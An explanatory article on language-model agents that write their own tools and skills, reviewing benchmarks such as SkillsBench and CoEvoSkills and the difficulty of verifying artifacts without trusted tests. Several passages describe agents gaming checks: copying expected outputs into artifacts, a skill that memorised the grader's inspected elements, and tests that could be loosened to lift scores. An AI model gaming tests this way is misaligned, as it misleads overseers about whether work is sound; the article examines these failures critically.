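# Agents that write their own tools and skills, and how to verify them without ground-truth tests

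## What these agents build, and why checking it is hard

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reading the result and choosing the next step. Most agents begin every task with the tools and instructions their developers gave them. Some also write code and instructions as they work and save them so they don't have to solve the same problem twice. If a saved procedure is faulty, the agent will repeat the fault in every task that uses it, and outside benchmarks there is seldom a trusted test that would have caught the fault.

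### Tools, skills and the library

The simplest thing such an agent can write is a *tool*, a single function or program that it can call. For example, a date parser converts "3 April 2026" to 2026-04-03. A *skill* is a package of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent reads before or during a task. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. In this format, a skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. A skill for monthly expense reports might include a SKILL.md with the order of work and the company's rules on foreign currency, a script that reads receipts, and another that fills in the spreadsheet.

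A tool lets an agent do something, while a skill also covers when to do it, what tends to go wrong and how to tell that the work is complete. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) models a skill as a triple (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main instruction document, *R* the attached resources and *C* the conditions under which an agent should load the skill. Each part can fail on its own. A script in *R* may have a bug, *M* may prescribe a sound script for the wrong kind of case, or *C* may be so vague that no agent ever loads the skill. Ordinary software tests are good at catching the bug but not much help with the other two problems.

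An agent's *artifacts* are the tools and skills it has written, and its *library* is where it keeps them for later tasks. The same library could hold both the date parser and the expense folder.

An agent builds an artifact in a cycle: it writes a first version, runs it on a task, gets feedback such as an error message or test result, revises the artifact, and stores or discards it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this cycle as an update rule. *A* is everything reusable about the agent, including its library. Running *A* on a task produces a piece of work *z*, a record of actions *τ* and feedback *f*. An update mechanism *U* then proposes a changed agent, *A*′ = *U*(*A*, *τ*, *f*). If the proposal is accepted, *A*′ goes on to the next task; otherwise *A* does. The difficulty is in deciding what should count as grounds for acceptance, which the rule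 does not specify.

### Where the feedback comes from

A ground-truth test is a check that people have good reason to trust, usually because its author established beforehand what a right result looks like. For the date parser, it could be a list of fifty date strings with their correct readings. Benchmarks have such tests because people did the work of writing them. For *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent skills, 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks with reference solutions and test scripts, and 87 of the tasks survived review. A manager who asks an agent to reconcile last month's expenses has not written a test. To write one that checks for the correct totals, somebody would have to compute them first, which would leave little for the agent to do. Some results are easier to check than to produce, and many software projects come with tests from earlier work. But Zhou, Hu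 and colleagues point out that a passing test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check.

How much of the ground truth reaches the agent differs from one system to the next, and three situations recur.

Sometimes the agent sees the tests and can read which assertion failed and by how much, which makes revision easy. But it can also copy the expected outputs into the artifact, which then passes without performing the task.

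In other systems, the trusted tests are *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees. The program that runs them, the *hidden grader*, returns only a score or a pass or fail. A "fail" doesn't show where the fault is, but an agent with unlimited submissions can still learn a lot from these results, because it can keep changing the artifact until some version passes.

In deployment, the agent usually has no ground-truth tests. Either it must write its own checks, or a second model, called a *surrogate verifier*, must write them without seeing any hidden tests. These substitute checks can accept a wrong result, called a *false pass*, and without ground truth, nobody notices.

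### A right answer and a sound artifact

Suppose an agent writes a date parser while processing an American company's invoices, and every total comes out right. The parser reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March. On a British invoice that date means 3 April, so the parser would get it wrong, and no test of the American totals would have revealed the error. Evidence that an answer is right is therefore only weak evidence that the artifact behind it is right for later use, and vice versa.

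Zhou, Hu and colleagues require this separation before saying that an agent has improved. A correct repair to a program establishes a result for one task. To show that the agent improved, researchers have to compare it with and without the retained change, under matched conditions, on *held-out inputs*, meaning inputs or tasks that were not used to write, revise or select the artifact. A failed attempt may also contain a correct diagnosis worth keeping. An agent that stores whatever passed and deletes whatever failed will therefore keep some artifacts that don't help with other tasks and lose some useful information, even with a perfect grader for the current task.

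### What SkillsBench measured

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help agents and whether agents can write their own. The first version, from February 2026, describes 86 tasks in 11 domains, reports results on 84 of them, and gives an average gain of 16.2 percentage points from skills written by human experts. The current version has 87 tasks in eight domains and reports a rise from 33.9% to 50.5%. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the 87 tasks with an earlier snapshot of 86 and finds 79 in common, some of them with altered instructions, skills or environments. CoEvoSkills, a system for writing skills, reports results on 85 tasks. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. The figures that follow come from the current version unless the first is named.

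Each task has an instruction written by a person, a container (an isolated computing environment) with the data, a reference solution and a hidden grader. The grader runs a script of assertions, without using a language model, and the agent passes only if all of them hold. Human experts wrote the *curated skills*, which must apply to a class of tasks and may not contain file names, constants or expected outputs from the task. Agents attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated ones, in 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that connects the model to its tools.

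Every combination did better with curated skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. A good skill often contributes one piece of professional practice. On a flood-risk task, agents without a skill improvised thresholds for river-gauge data and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with a curated skill that specified the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and the function calls to fit it. But curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed a complex procedure where a simple one would have worked.

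The normalized gain, *g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀), is the net share of failures that the skills removed, where *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ is the rate with them. It averages 25.5%. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) ran the same public tasks on a partly newer set of models and found a similar rise in pass rate, from 36.28% to 50.80%. Because Vals AI reused the tasks and worked with the benchmark's makers, its run supports the measurement more than it independently tests the claim. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on the makers' own 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for skills in public circulation.

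The third condition, self-generated skills, replaces the expert with the agent. One session, the creator, receives the task without its curated skills and writes a skill, under instructions not to solve the task. A second session, the solver, then attempts the task with that skill in place of the curated one. *SkillsBench* reports the condition for three combinations, with these pass rates in per cent:

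| Harness and model | No skill | Self-generated skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with none. A few runs with self-generated skills are missing, but they would add at most about three points even if all of them had passed. In the first version, Li and colleagues used a simpler protocol and prompted the agent to write down relevant procedures before solving the task. Over five combinations, the average score was 1.3 points lower than with no skill, though one model did slightly better. Skills written in one pass did not help on average under either protocol. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic skills, calls for independent replication of the early results. Vals AI's run does not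 provide it because it did not test self-generated skills.

The makers' own audit suggests that these results do not establish whether models can write useful skills. In ten of twelve audited runs under Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened the generated skill, so its content cannot have caused either the passes or the failures. Agents also have trouble finding the right curated skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially as agents had to select skills for themselves. Under Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared one sandbox and one trial, and in one task writing the skill used up the run before the solver had produced anything. The Claude Code trials were therefore not *fresh runs*, in which a new session starts in a clean environment with only the finished artifact.

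Some generated skills did harm because they were wrong. For a task that computes a mass from a 3D scan, the creator wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and built a thousandfold conversion into a script. Both solver runs executed the script without questioning it and submitted a mass off by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. The curated skill warns against this assumption. But people write and revise even trusted hidden tests, and ten days after these runs the maintainers patched this task's grader to accept the millimetre reading as well.

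The clearest success in the audit is more troubling than the failures. On a task about unstable web-page layouts, the self-generated skill led to a pass and the curated one did not. The creator had worked inside the graded environment, and the SKILL.md it wrote named that application's faulty components and listed every page element the grader inspects. The answer was right, but the skill was close to worthless because it only recorded the answers for that one instance.

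The result on self-generated skills thus reflects a mixture of bad content, skills that no solver found and interference between the two sessions. *SkillsBench* acknowledges this, and the data do not show how much each contributed. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and obtained a more favourable result. It took 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, and kept only those on which an agent passed at most half of ten attempts at each instance without a skill and could succeed with a human-written one. Each method wrote its skill once per task, from a single example, and a fixed solver then applied it to several instances with changed data or phrasing. Single-pass skills written by one of the six models raised the pass rate to 30.3%, compared with 10.2% with no skill and 74.5% with human-written ones.

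The selection probably explains part of the difference from SkillsBench, because a mediocre skill can do little harm on tasks that an unaided agent nearly always fails. The method of writing skills matters too. With the same model, a version of Anthropic's skill-creator pipeline, which the creators in SkillsBench used as an aid, reached only 16.7%. A round of revision based on the agent's own feedback gave 26.5%, below the single pass, while revision with hints from a teacher with access to the human-written skills gave 34.0%.

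## Writing and revising a tool or skill

Revision helps only if the agent gets new information between drafts. An error message can show that a script crashed on line 18, which gives the agent a place to start, but an agent that only rereads the script may replace a correct line with a wrong one. Systems that write tools and skills differ mainly in how they get this information, and also in what makes the agent start and stop writing.

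### Voyager

The usual starting point is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The agent writes JavaScript functions to control its character and keeps the ones that work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the baseline on which later systems build.

GPT-4, the language model behind Voyager, starts the loop by proposing a task that suits the character's inventory, surroundings and record of successes and failures. If the task is to craft a stone shovel, GPT-4 writes a function to do it. The prompt for writing the function contains the basic control commands, the five most relevant skills in the library and the current state of the game. It also includes an instruction to make the function "generic and reusable", because later functions will call it.

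Voyager then runs the function. The game reports problems in play, for instance that the shovel needs two more sticks. The JavaScript interpreter reports faults in the code, such as a request for an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the game state and judges whether the character has completed the task. If not, it suggests how to finish. All this feedback goes into the prompt for the next version. Once the critic judges the task complete, Voyager stores the function under a description of what it does. After four rounds without success, Voyager moves on to another task and may retry this one later.

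In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, more than removing either the game's messages or the interpreter's errors. It's not clear how much of that loss came from missing advice about the code, because the critic also decides when to move on. Without it, an agent could abandon tasks too early or keep repeating finished ones.

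Good feedback was not sufficient either. Wang and colleagues gave the same critic and execution errors to Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model comments on its own failures. Reflexion did not craft even a wooden tool in three runs. They attribute this to the open-ended goal of exploring, which is hard to act on unless something breaks it into tasks of suitable difficulty. When they replaced Voyager's choice of tasks with a random one, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items.

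The stored functions were useful later. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four new tasks. With its library, it completed all of them in all three runs, in 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed to make a diamond pickaxe in one run.

Voyager's critic is a language model, but it is given the inventory, so it can base its verdict on what happened in the game. It still sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. An error like this keeps a working skill out of the library. A false pass would do more damage, because it would add a faulty function that later functions could call.

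Two other projects from 2023 had language models write tools for ordinary reasoning problems. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. The expensive model writes a Python function from a few solved examples, turns three more examples into unit tests and runs them. If the function passes, the cheap model uses it on all later problems of that type, so the user pays for the expensive model only while it makes the tool. Qian and colleagues' CREATOR separates the abstract reasoning needed to design a tool from the concrete reasoning needed to apply it. According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), CREATOR's test set has 2,000 problems that existing tools and code packages can't adequately solve, and ChatGPT reached up to 75.5% accuracy on them when given extra hints.

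### When to start writing

Voyager writes skills for practice, so it builds a library before the skills are needed. This makes sense in a game where almost every basic skill will eventually be useful. In an office, an agent that practised this way could spend most of its budget on tools nobody needs.

An agent can instead wait to create a tool until it needs one. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse in Multimodal Reasoning* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that answers questions in mathematics, science and image understanding. When its agent asks for a tool and the library has none that fits, the agent files a "build ticket" with a summary of the sub-problem. A separate loop writes the tool, tests it and returns it, which keeps debugging output out of the conversation in which the agent is answering the question. A tool written this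 way has at least one real use, but because it is based on a single case, it may fit that case too closely.

An agent may also fail to notice that it needs a tool. If it can get by with a string of clumsy commands, no failed tool search will prompt it to write one. Live-SWE-agent addresses this by repeatedly asking the agent whether it needs a new tool.

### Live-SWE-agent

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent write tools while it repaired software. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model a Unix shell as its only tool. They kept the program's loop and changed only the text that the model reads.

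In the opening prompt, the agent is now told that it can write its own tools as Python scripts and is asked to create at least a simple editing tool. According to the prompt, a tool "does not need to be general" and should help with the task at hand. After each command, the agent is prompted with a short message to reflect on its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help. The message includes a warning not to forgo a tool just because basic shell commands can do the same thing.

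Xia, Wang and colleagues have the agent write tools as it works, because at the start it doesn't yet know what it will need. One repair was to openlibrary, a book-cataloguing program whose test data included files in MARC, a format for library records. The agent wrote a script to print these records in readable form, which wasn't an obvious need until it had begun investigating the fault.

Some of these tools also improve the feedback the agent gets. The standard shell command for replacing text, sed, reports success even if it can't find the text to replace, so an agent may continue as if it had edited the file. The agent's own editing tool printed a warning in that case. Voyager's functions similarly post progress messages in the game's chat. Whoever writes the prompt for a tool-writing agent can ask for this kind of feedback, which takes a line or two of code.

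On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests to grade the repairs, the share of issues solved rose by three to five percentage points with each of four models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 70.6% to 75.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 77.4%. The average cost per issue rose by at most 12 cents. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8% of issues with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-made viewing and editing tools, solved 43.6% with the same model. But Xia, Wang and colleagues took the comparison figures from published runs where they could, so chance or differences in set-up could explain part of these small gaps.

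They tested the reflection message on 50 problems. The agent solved 62% without tools, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned them, and 76% when the message also followed each step. The number of tools per problem rose only from 2.92 to 3.28, so if the message helped, it probably did so by making the tools more relevant. The size of the effect is doubtful, though. Twelve points on 50 problems is only six problems, and the total gain of 14 points on this subset is nearly three times the same model's gain on all 500.

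When GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, wrote its own tools, its score on the same 50 problems fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Anyone who adds a tool-writing step should therefore test the agent with and without it, on the model they plan to use.

Live-SWE-agent can use narrow tools because it discards them when the task ends. A script that reads only one repository's file format is good enough if it helps with that repair, since the benchmark grades only the repair. Making the script more general would take extra work and bring no benefit. Voyager keeps its functions, so they need to be generic. Xia, Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions of Live-SWE-agent could save useful tools as skills for later tasks. A script written for a single task would then need a new draft and new tests before it went into a library.

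### What one attempt achieves

A tool for repeated use needs a clear name, well-defined inputs and correct behaviour in cases its author never saw. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, measure these properties separately. Their benchmark contains 86 servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, with 508 tools between them. A model reads a description of what users need, with no specification, and has to decide which tools to offer and then write them. *Tool-Genesis* expresses this as

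*P*(*s*, *e* | *x*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) · *P*(*e* | *s*),

where *x* is the requirement, *s* the interface (the tools' names, inputs and descriptions) and *e* the working code. The code depends on the interface, so a model that leaves out a necessary input can't make up for it with good programming.

The first layer of measurement checks whether the server starts, responds and lists its tools in the right format. The second compares the interface with a reference version using an F1 score, which is high only if the model has included most of the reference tools and few others. In the third, unit tests check what the tools return, and a strict version includes boundary cases and invalid inputs. The last layer measures usefulness. A fixed agent tries to complete tasks with the new tools, and a language model judges the results. Xia, Hu and colleagues then compare the agent's success with what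 it achieves using the reference tools.

They ran each model in two ways. In the first it wrote everything in one attempt. In the second it had up to ten steps in which it could run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and repair it. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | Server runs | Interface match | Strict unit tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
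| GPT-5.1, with execution | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1, one attempt | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.129 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4.1, with execution | 0.756 | 0.691 | 0.145 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with execution | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.255 | 0.581 |

GPT-5.1 was the best model at writing tools in one attempt, but even its tools scored only 16% on the strict tests. Running the code helped most when the first draft didn't run at all. The share of Gemini's servers that started rose from 14% to 98%, and its other scores rose too. GPT-4.1's servers mostly worked already, and its strict test score barely changed. Even when models could run their code, none scored above 25.5% on the strict tests. Running the code evidently helps a model notice that a server won't start, but helps much less with noticing that a tool returns the wrong value.

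The exact numbers need some caution because the running text of *Tool-Genesis* gives different values for several results, including 0.726 instead of 0.255 for Gemini on the strict tests. Many of the unit tests also come from recorded calls to the reference tools, so a sensible tool that formats its output differently might fail.

### Which feedback makes revision work

An execution error is useful because it comes from outside the model. The interpreter stops at a missing function even if the code looked plausible to the model that wrote it. A model that rereads its own work has no such evidence and may repeat its original mistake. In the SkillsBench example, an agent that assumed a 3D scan was in millimetres would probably assume so again when reviewing its script.

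Huang and colleagues made this point about reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review and correct their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy generally stayed flat or fell. They also noted that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but the correct answers aren't available in deployment.

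These results come from 2023 models, so the effect may differ in size for current ones. Zhong and colleagues more recently found a similar pattern for skills, where revision improved on a single draft only with a teacher's hints. The *Tool-Genesis* results are also consistent with this pattern, but they don't isolate the cause. Its second method gave models both a sandbox and more steps, and the main comparison doesn't test models that had ten steps to reread their code but couldn't run it.

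Execution errors don't reveal every mistake. The script with the wrong unit ran without an error. To find a mistake like that, the agent needs evidence about the result, such as the known mass of a similar object. Voyager gets this kind of evidence from the inventory, but most office tasks have no source as convenient.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCreate* that a score is a poor guide to revision because it doesn't show why an attempt failed. An optimiser given only scores has to try many variants and test each one on many tasks. They cite ADAS, an earlier system that cost about $500 to generate a single agent with only 20 sample tasks. In ReCreate, one agent looks for the cause of another's failure by reading the record of its actions, the results of running its code and the evaluation logs.

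One of their cases comes from software repair. Agents often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the grader with an empty patch. The score was the same as for a failed repair, but the record showed that the agent had made a repair and then committed it too early. Adding a step to inspect the changes before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. In another case, agents kept judging statistical models by their accuracy on the training data, and the remedy was a written rule to set some data aside. Neither fault was in a tool's code, so an agent that maintains a skill should also be able to change its instructions and the order of its steps. DRAFT, a system by Ren and colleagues, rewrites a tool's documentation and leaves its code alone, because many failed calls come from misunderstanding what the tool does.

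The more detailed the feedback on one failure, the more easily an agent can write a fix that suits only that task. Hao and colleagues' system therefore waits until it has collected a proposed change and its justification from each task in a batch, then combines the proposals that reflect a pattern across the domain. This takes more runs and requires a supply of similar tasks with a trusted way to grade them. A deployed agent would still have the record of its actions, but usually not the grader's output.

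### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. Voyager gives up on a task if it hasn't succeeded after four rounds, which limits the effort it wastes when GPT-4 proposes something impossible, such as making a copper sword, an item the game doesn't have. A budget only limits how long the agent tries, so the agent also needs some test of success to decide when to accept an artifact.

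An agent that accepts its work too early spends less but produces a bad tool. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, Wölflein and colleagues (2025) built ToolMaker, which turns the code published with scientific papers into callable tools. They withheld the unit tests that decided whether a tool was correct. ToolMaker took 21.8 actions and cost $0.94 per tool on average. OpenHands, a general coding agent given similar prompts with extra encouragement to test its work, took 7.5 actions and cost $0.15, but it failed to produce a correct tool on most tasks. A general instruction to test was therefore not enough, though more steps might not have helped OpenHands either, since the two systems differ in other ways.

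UCT sets a stricter condition for ending the loop. Its model writes the tool and a test script together, then revises them until the tests pass and a separate critic model approves the code. Shen and colleagues built their library this way without reference answers. On 959 questions, the system raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking from 60.2% to 83.2%, so a loop with no ground truth can produce tools that help. It's hard to tell how much the critic adds. Shen and colleagues report 69.1% without it and 77.3% with it, before a later step that tidies the library. But the scores without the critic match those of an earlier system, CRAFT, to two decimal places in mathematics, in science and overall, so it's unclear whether they come from a separate experiment.

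If the model misreads the build ticket, it can write the same misreading into both the tool and the test script. The tool will then pass, and more rounds won't fix the problem.

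## Writing substitute tests when the real ones are hidden

One way to keep a model's misreading of a task out of the tests is to have a separate model session write them. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one session, the generator, writes a skill and uses it to attempt a task. A second session, the surrogate verifier, writes tests for the output files without seeing how the generator produced them. The benchmark's own tests stay inside a hidden grader, which is supposed to return only a pass or a fail.

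Skills made this way scored far higher on SkillsBench than skills written by human experts. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage came from the substitute tests, because the hidden grader helped guide the writing of the skills and then produced the final scores on the same tasks.

### What each session receives

The generator works in the task's container, with the instruction, the data files, reference documents, its current skill and every diagnosis so far. Its prompt requires it to write or update the skill first, then do the task by calling the skill's functions. It may not correct an output file by hand, and it must write any patch it makes to a function during the task back into the skill. Without these rules, an agent could repair its answer but leave the faulty script in the skill, and a passing test would then be no evidence that the skill works.

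The surrogate is a separate session of the same model. It receives the task instruction and the output files, and in later rounds its own previous test script. It doesn't receive the generator's reasoning, code or skill. It writes a set *V* of *n* assertions, short checks that a program can run without a model, for instance that a results file exists and holds a single positive number. Its score for the output files *x* is the share of assertions that hold:

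*R̃*(*x*, *V*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *e*ₖ(*x*),

where *e*ₖ(*x*) is 1 if assertion *k* holds and 0 otherwise. Only a score of 1 counts as a pass. If the score is lower, the surrogate also writes a diagnosis, which lists the failed assertions, gives a probable cause and suggests a revision. The generator reads it together with the earlier diagnoses and writes the next version of the skill.

In at least one run, the surrogate must have had access to the task's input files, because Zhang and colleagues report that it analysed the raw data itself. The published description of what the surrogate receives is therefore incomplete. This access doesn't weaken the surrogate's separation from the generator, and on many tasks a checker could do little without the inputs.

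The surrogate runs in a separate session because the generator's context is full of its reasons for writing the script as it did, which makes it a poor judge of the script. Zhang and colleagues claim that this isolation makes the surrogate's tests conditionally independent of the generator's internal state. This is right about the flow of information, because given the instruction and the output files, nothing else in the generator's session can influence the tests. But the two sessions' mistakes may not be independent, since the same model reads the same instruction in both. Suppose the wording of one task in ten always misleads the model, and the wording of the other nine never does. Each session then errs on 10% of tasks. If the errors were independent, both sessions would be wrong on 1% of tasks, but here both are wrong on the same 10%, and the surrogate's tests catch none of the errors.

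The surrogate also reads the output before it writes its tests. This lets it refer to real file names and columns, but its tests may describe what the output contains instead of what it should contain. A person who has just read a total of 4,310 is more likely to test that the total is positive than to work out that it should have been 4,130.

### When the tests change

While any assertion fails, the test suite stays fixed and only the skill may change. If both could change at once, the surrogate might drop an assertion that the skill couldn't satisfy, which would raise the score without improving the skill.

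Once every assertion holds, the hidden grader scores a fresh run that uses the skill. If the run fails, the surrogate rereads its test script and the latest output and writes a more demanding suite, without being told which hidden test failed. The generator must then satisfy the new suite before the skill goes back to the grader. The system allows up to five grader rounds and 15 repairs in response to the surrogate, and keeps the version with the best grader score.

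A single fail is useful even though it doesn't locate the fault in the skill. It usually shows that the surrogate accepted something it shouldn't have, so the natural response is to write stricter tests. But because the grader marks a fresh run, it may also fail a skill whose output was correct the first time if the new agent misunderstands its instructions. Stricter tests of the original output won't help much with that.

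A wrong assertion is a more serious problem for this rule. The suite doesn't change until the skill passes it, so a correct skill that fails a mistaken test can't reach the grader, the only part of the system that could show that it is correct. The generator has to make its output match the mistaken test or use up its repairs. Something close to this happened in the run that Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail.

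### The exoplanet run

A star dims slightly each time a planet passes in front of it, once per orbit. The task supplies brightness measurements from TESS, a space telescope, and asks for the orbital period in days to five decimal places. The star's brightness also changes as it rotates, which hides the dips. The hidden grader runs four tests, which check the period's accuracy, format and precision, and whether it is an alias. An alias is a wrong period, such as half or twice the true one, that can also seem to fit the dips.

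| Round | Surrogate's tests passed | Hidden tests passed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | not run | The first script had bugs |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | not run | The agent had not completed its checklist of required steps |
| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 | The period was not precise enough |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 | The precision was right, but the alias test failed |
| 5 | 19 of 22 | not run | The surrogate rejected the new output |
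| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 | The skill passed |

In the first round, the surrogate caught a script that didn't work, which is the kind of failure ordinary tests catch well. The script searched for dips with Box Least Squares, a standard method that treats each dip as a rectangular notch. By the second round, the agent had fixed the bugs and all 15 assertions passed. The controlling program still didn't call the grader, because the agent must first finish a list of steps, including a review of the skill against the full instruction. This avoids using one of the five grader rounds on unfinished work.

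The third round produced a false pass. The surrogate had run its own Box Least Squares search on the data and accepted any period within 1% of its result. For a period of about 3.24 days, that allows an error of roughly 47 minutes either way. The hidden test required a match to the fifth decimal place, so the error had to be less than a second.

The surrogate expanded its suite to 20 tests after the grader's first rejection and to 22 after the second. Meanwhile, the agent tried a different way of removing the star's own variation, then switched its search method to Transit Least Squares, which models the rounded shape of a real dip. It also added a broad search followed by a narrow one around the best candidate, and a check of half and double the period.

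In round 5 the stricter surrogate made the opposite mistake and rejected a value more accurate than its own. It had added a comparison with its own Box Least Squares estimate of 3.24158 days, and it failed the agent's improved method for returning 3.24156, a difference of less than two seconds. *CoEvoSkills* lists this round in a table as one in which the surrogate caught a regression, but describes it in the text as the surrogate's error. The text also attributes the grader's second rejection to precision, while the table gives the alias test as the cause. It's also unclear how the skill got from 19 to 22 passes. If the suite stayed fixed, as the rule requires, the agent should have had to move its answer towards the surrogate's less accurate one, yet the final answer satisfied the hidden test.

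Zhang and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can't replace the hidden grader, partly because it couldn't infer how much precision the hidden test required. But their task description mentions five decimal places, so the surrogate may well have had this requirement. The main problem was that it had no better method than the agent for finding the right value. A checker that recomputes an answer has to allow for its own error. It accepts wrong answers if the tolerance is wide and rejects answers better than its own if the tolerance is narrow, so no tolerance would have let this surrogate confirm the fifth decimal place.

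A checker can sometimes get around this by testing a consequence of the answer. If a proposed period is half an hour too long, the predicted dips will be five hours late after ten orbits, and the surrogate could detect the mismatch in the data without a second estimate of the period. This check would have been much stricter than the 1% rule, though it probably wouldn't have determined the last decimal either.

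### Results on SkillsBench

Zhang and colleagues report results on 85 SkillsBench tasks, though other versions of the paper refer to 86 or 87. The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with five runs per condition.

| Condition | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6 |
| Skill from a prompt with five planning steps | 30.7 |
| Skill written in one pass | 32.0 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, with separate sessions for writing and solving | 34.1 |
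| Curated skill | 53.5 |
| CoEvoSkills | 71.1 |

With GPT-5.2 instead of Claude as both author and solver, the rate still rose from 29.6% to 69.8%, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. In the curated and CoEvoSkills conditions, Zhang and colleagues told the solver to load the relevant skill before starting, because agents often failed to find installed skills without that instruction. This makes the comparison more informative than the self-generated condition in SkillsBench, where many solvers never opened the skill.

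A gain of 40 points over no skill is far too large to be chance, as the pass rate in the weaker self-generated conditions varied by only about three to five points between runs. It is less certain that the gain shows agents can write better skills than people can, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. Their explanation is that the agents' skills suit the way models reason. The evolved skills did beat the curated ones in nine of 11 professional domains, by as much as 56.9 points in finance. But the human experts had to write for a whole class of tasks, while CoEvoSkills writes a separate skill for each task, with functions that produce that task's output files, and revises it until that task's grader accepts it.

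The exoplanet skills show the difference. The human experts supplied five documents, 1,096 lines in total, that describe three search methods without choosing between them and include no ready-made code. The evolved skill has 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python. It prescribes one method, checks for aliases automatically and prints the answer to five decimals. A new agent that used it passed all five trials. Better engineering surely helped, since tested code is easier to reuse than a description of it, but it also helped that somebody had already solved the problem.

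Results with other models also don't show whether the skills hold general procedures or stored solutions. Zhang and colleagues gave the skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 to six more models, with three runs each. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 10.4% to 54.5%, slightly above the score of the much stronger Opus with curated skills, and Mistral Large 3 rose from 4.9% to 43.1%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the skills contain reusable structure and not just quirks that suit one model. The gains do show that the skills help models other than the one that wrote them. But all the models attempted the same tasks Opus had written the skills for, and a nearly complete stored solution would help all of them, especially the weakest, just as a general procedure could. Only tests on new inputs and new tasks can tell the two apart.

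### What the hidden grader contributed

The project page for CoEvoSkills advertises "No GT supervision", where GT stands for ground truth. This is true in the sense that the agents never read the hidden tests, but the method still depends on a trusted grader. A diagram on the same page shows a ground-truth grader returning a pass or fail and so triggering stricter tests. The grader's verdicts determine when the surrogate must write harder tests, when the loop may stop and which version of the skill is kept. The final evaluation then uses the same grader on the same tasks.

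In principle, the pass/fail verdicts leak very little. If the loop ends at the first pass, five verdicts can produce only six histories: a pass in one of the five rounds, or no pass at all. That is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per task, far too little to convey a period to five decimal places. But the verdicts can still reject a finished candidate that looks right and isn't, and a deployed agent doesn't get that check.

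The leak may also have been larger than the method allows. In the exoplanet run, the grader's scores appear as 75%, 75% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues say the agent abandoned its search method because of the repeated 75%, and would otherwise have kept adjusting parameters indefinitely. An agent that sees a score of three out of four can infer that it is close and has one thing left to fix, which it couldn't infer from a fail alone. Perhaps only the researchers saw the percentages, and the agent learned only that it had failed twice. One version of the generator's prompt instructs it to treat the grader's feedback purely as pass or fail, but the case study's explanation doesn't fit that instruction. Choosing the best version by grader score doesn't fit it either, because under strict pass or fail all the failed versions would tie.

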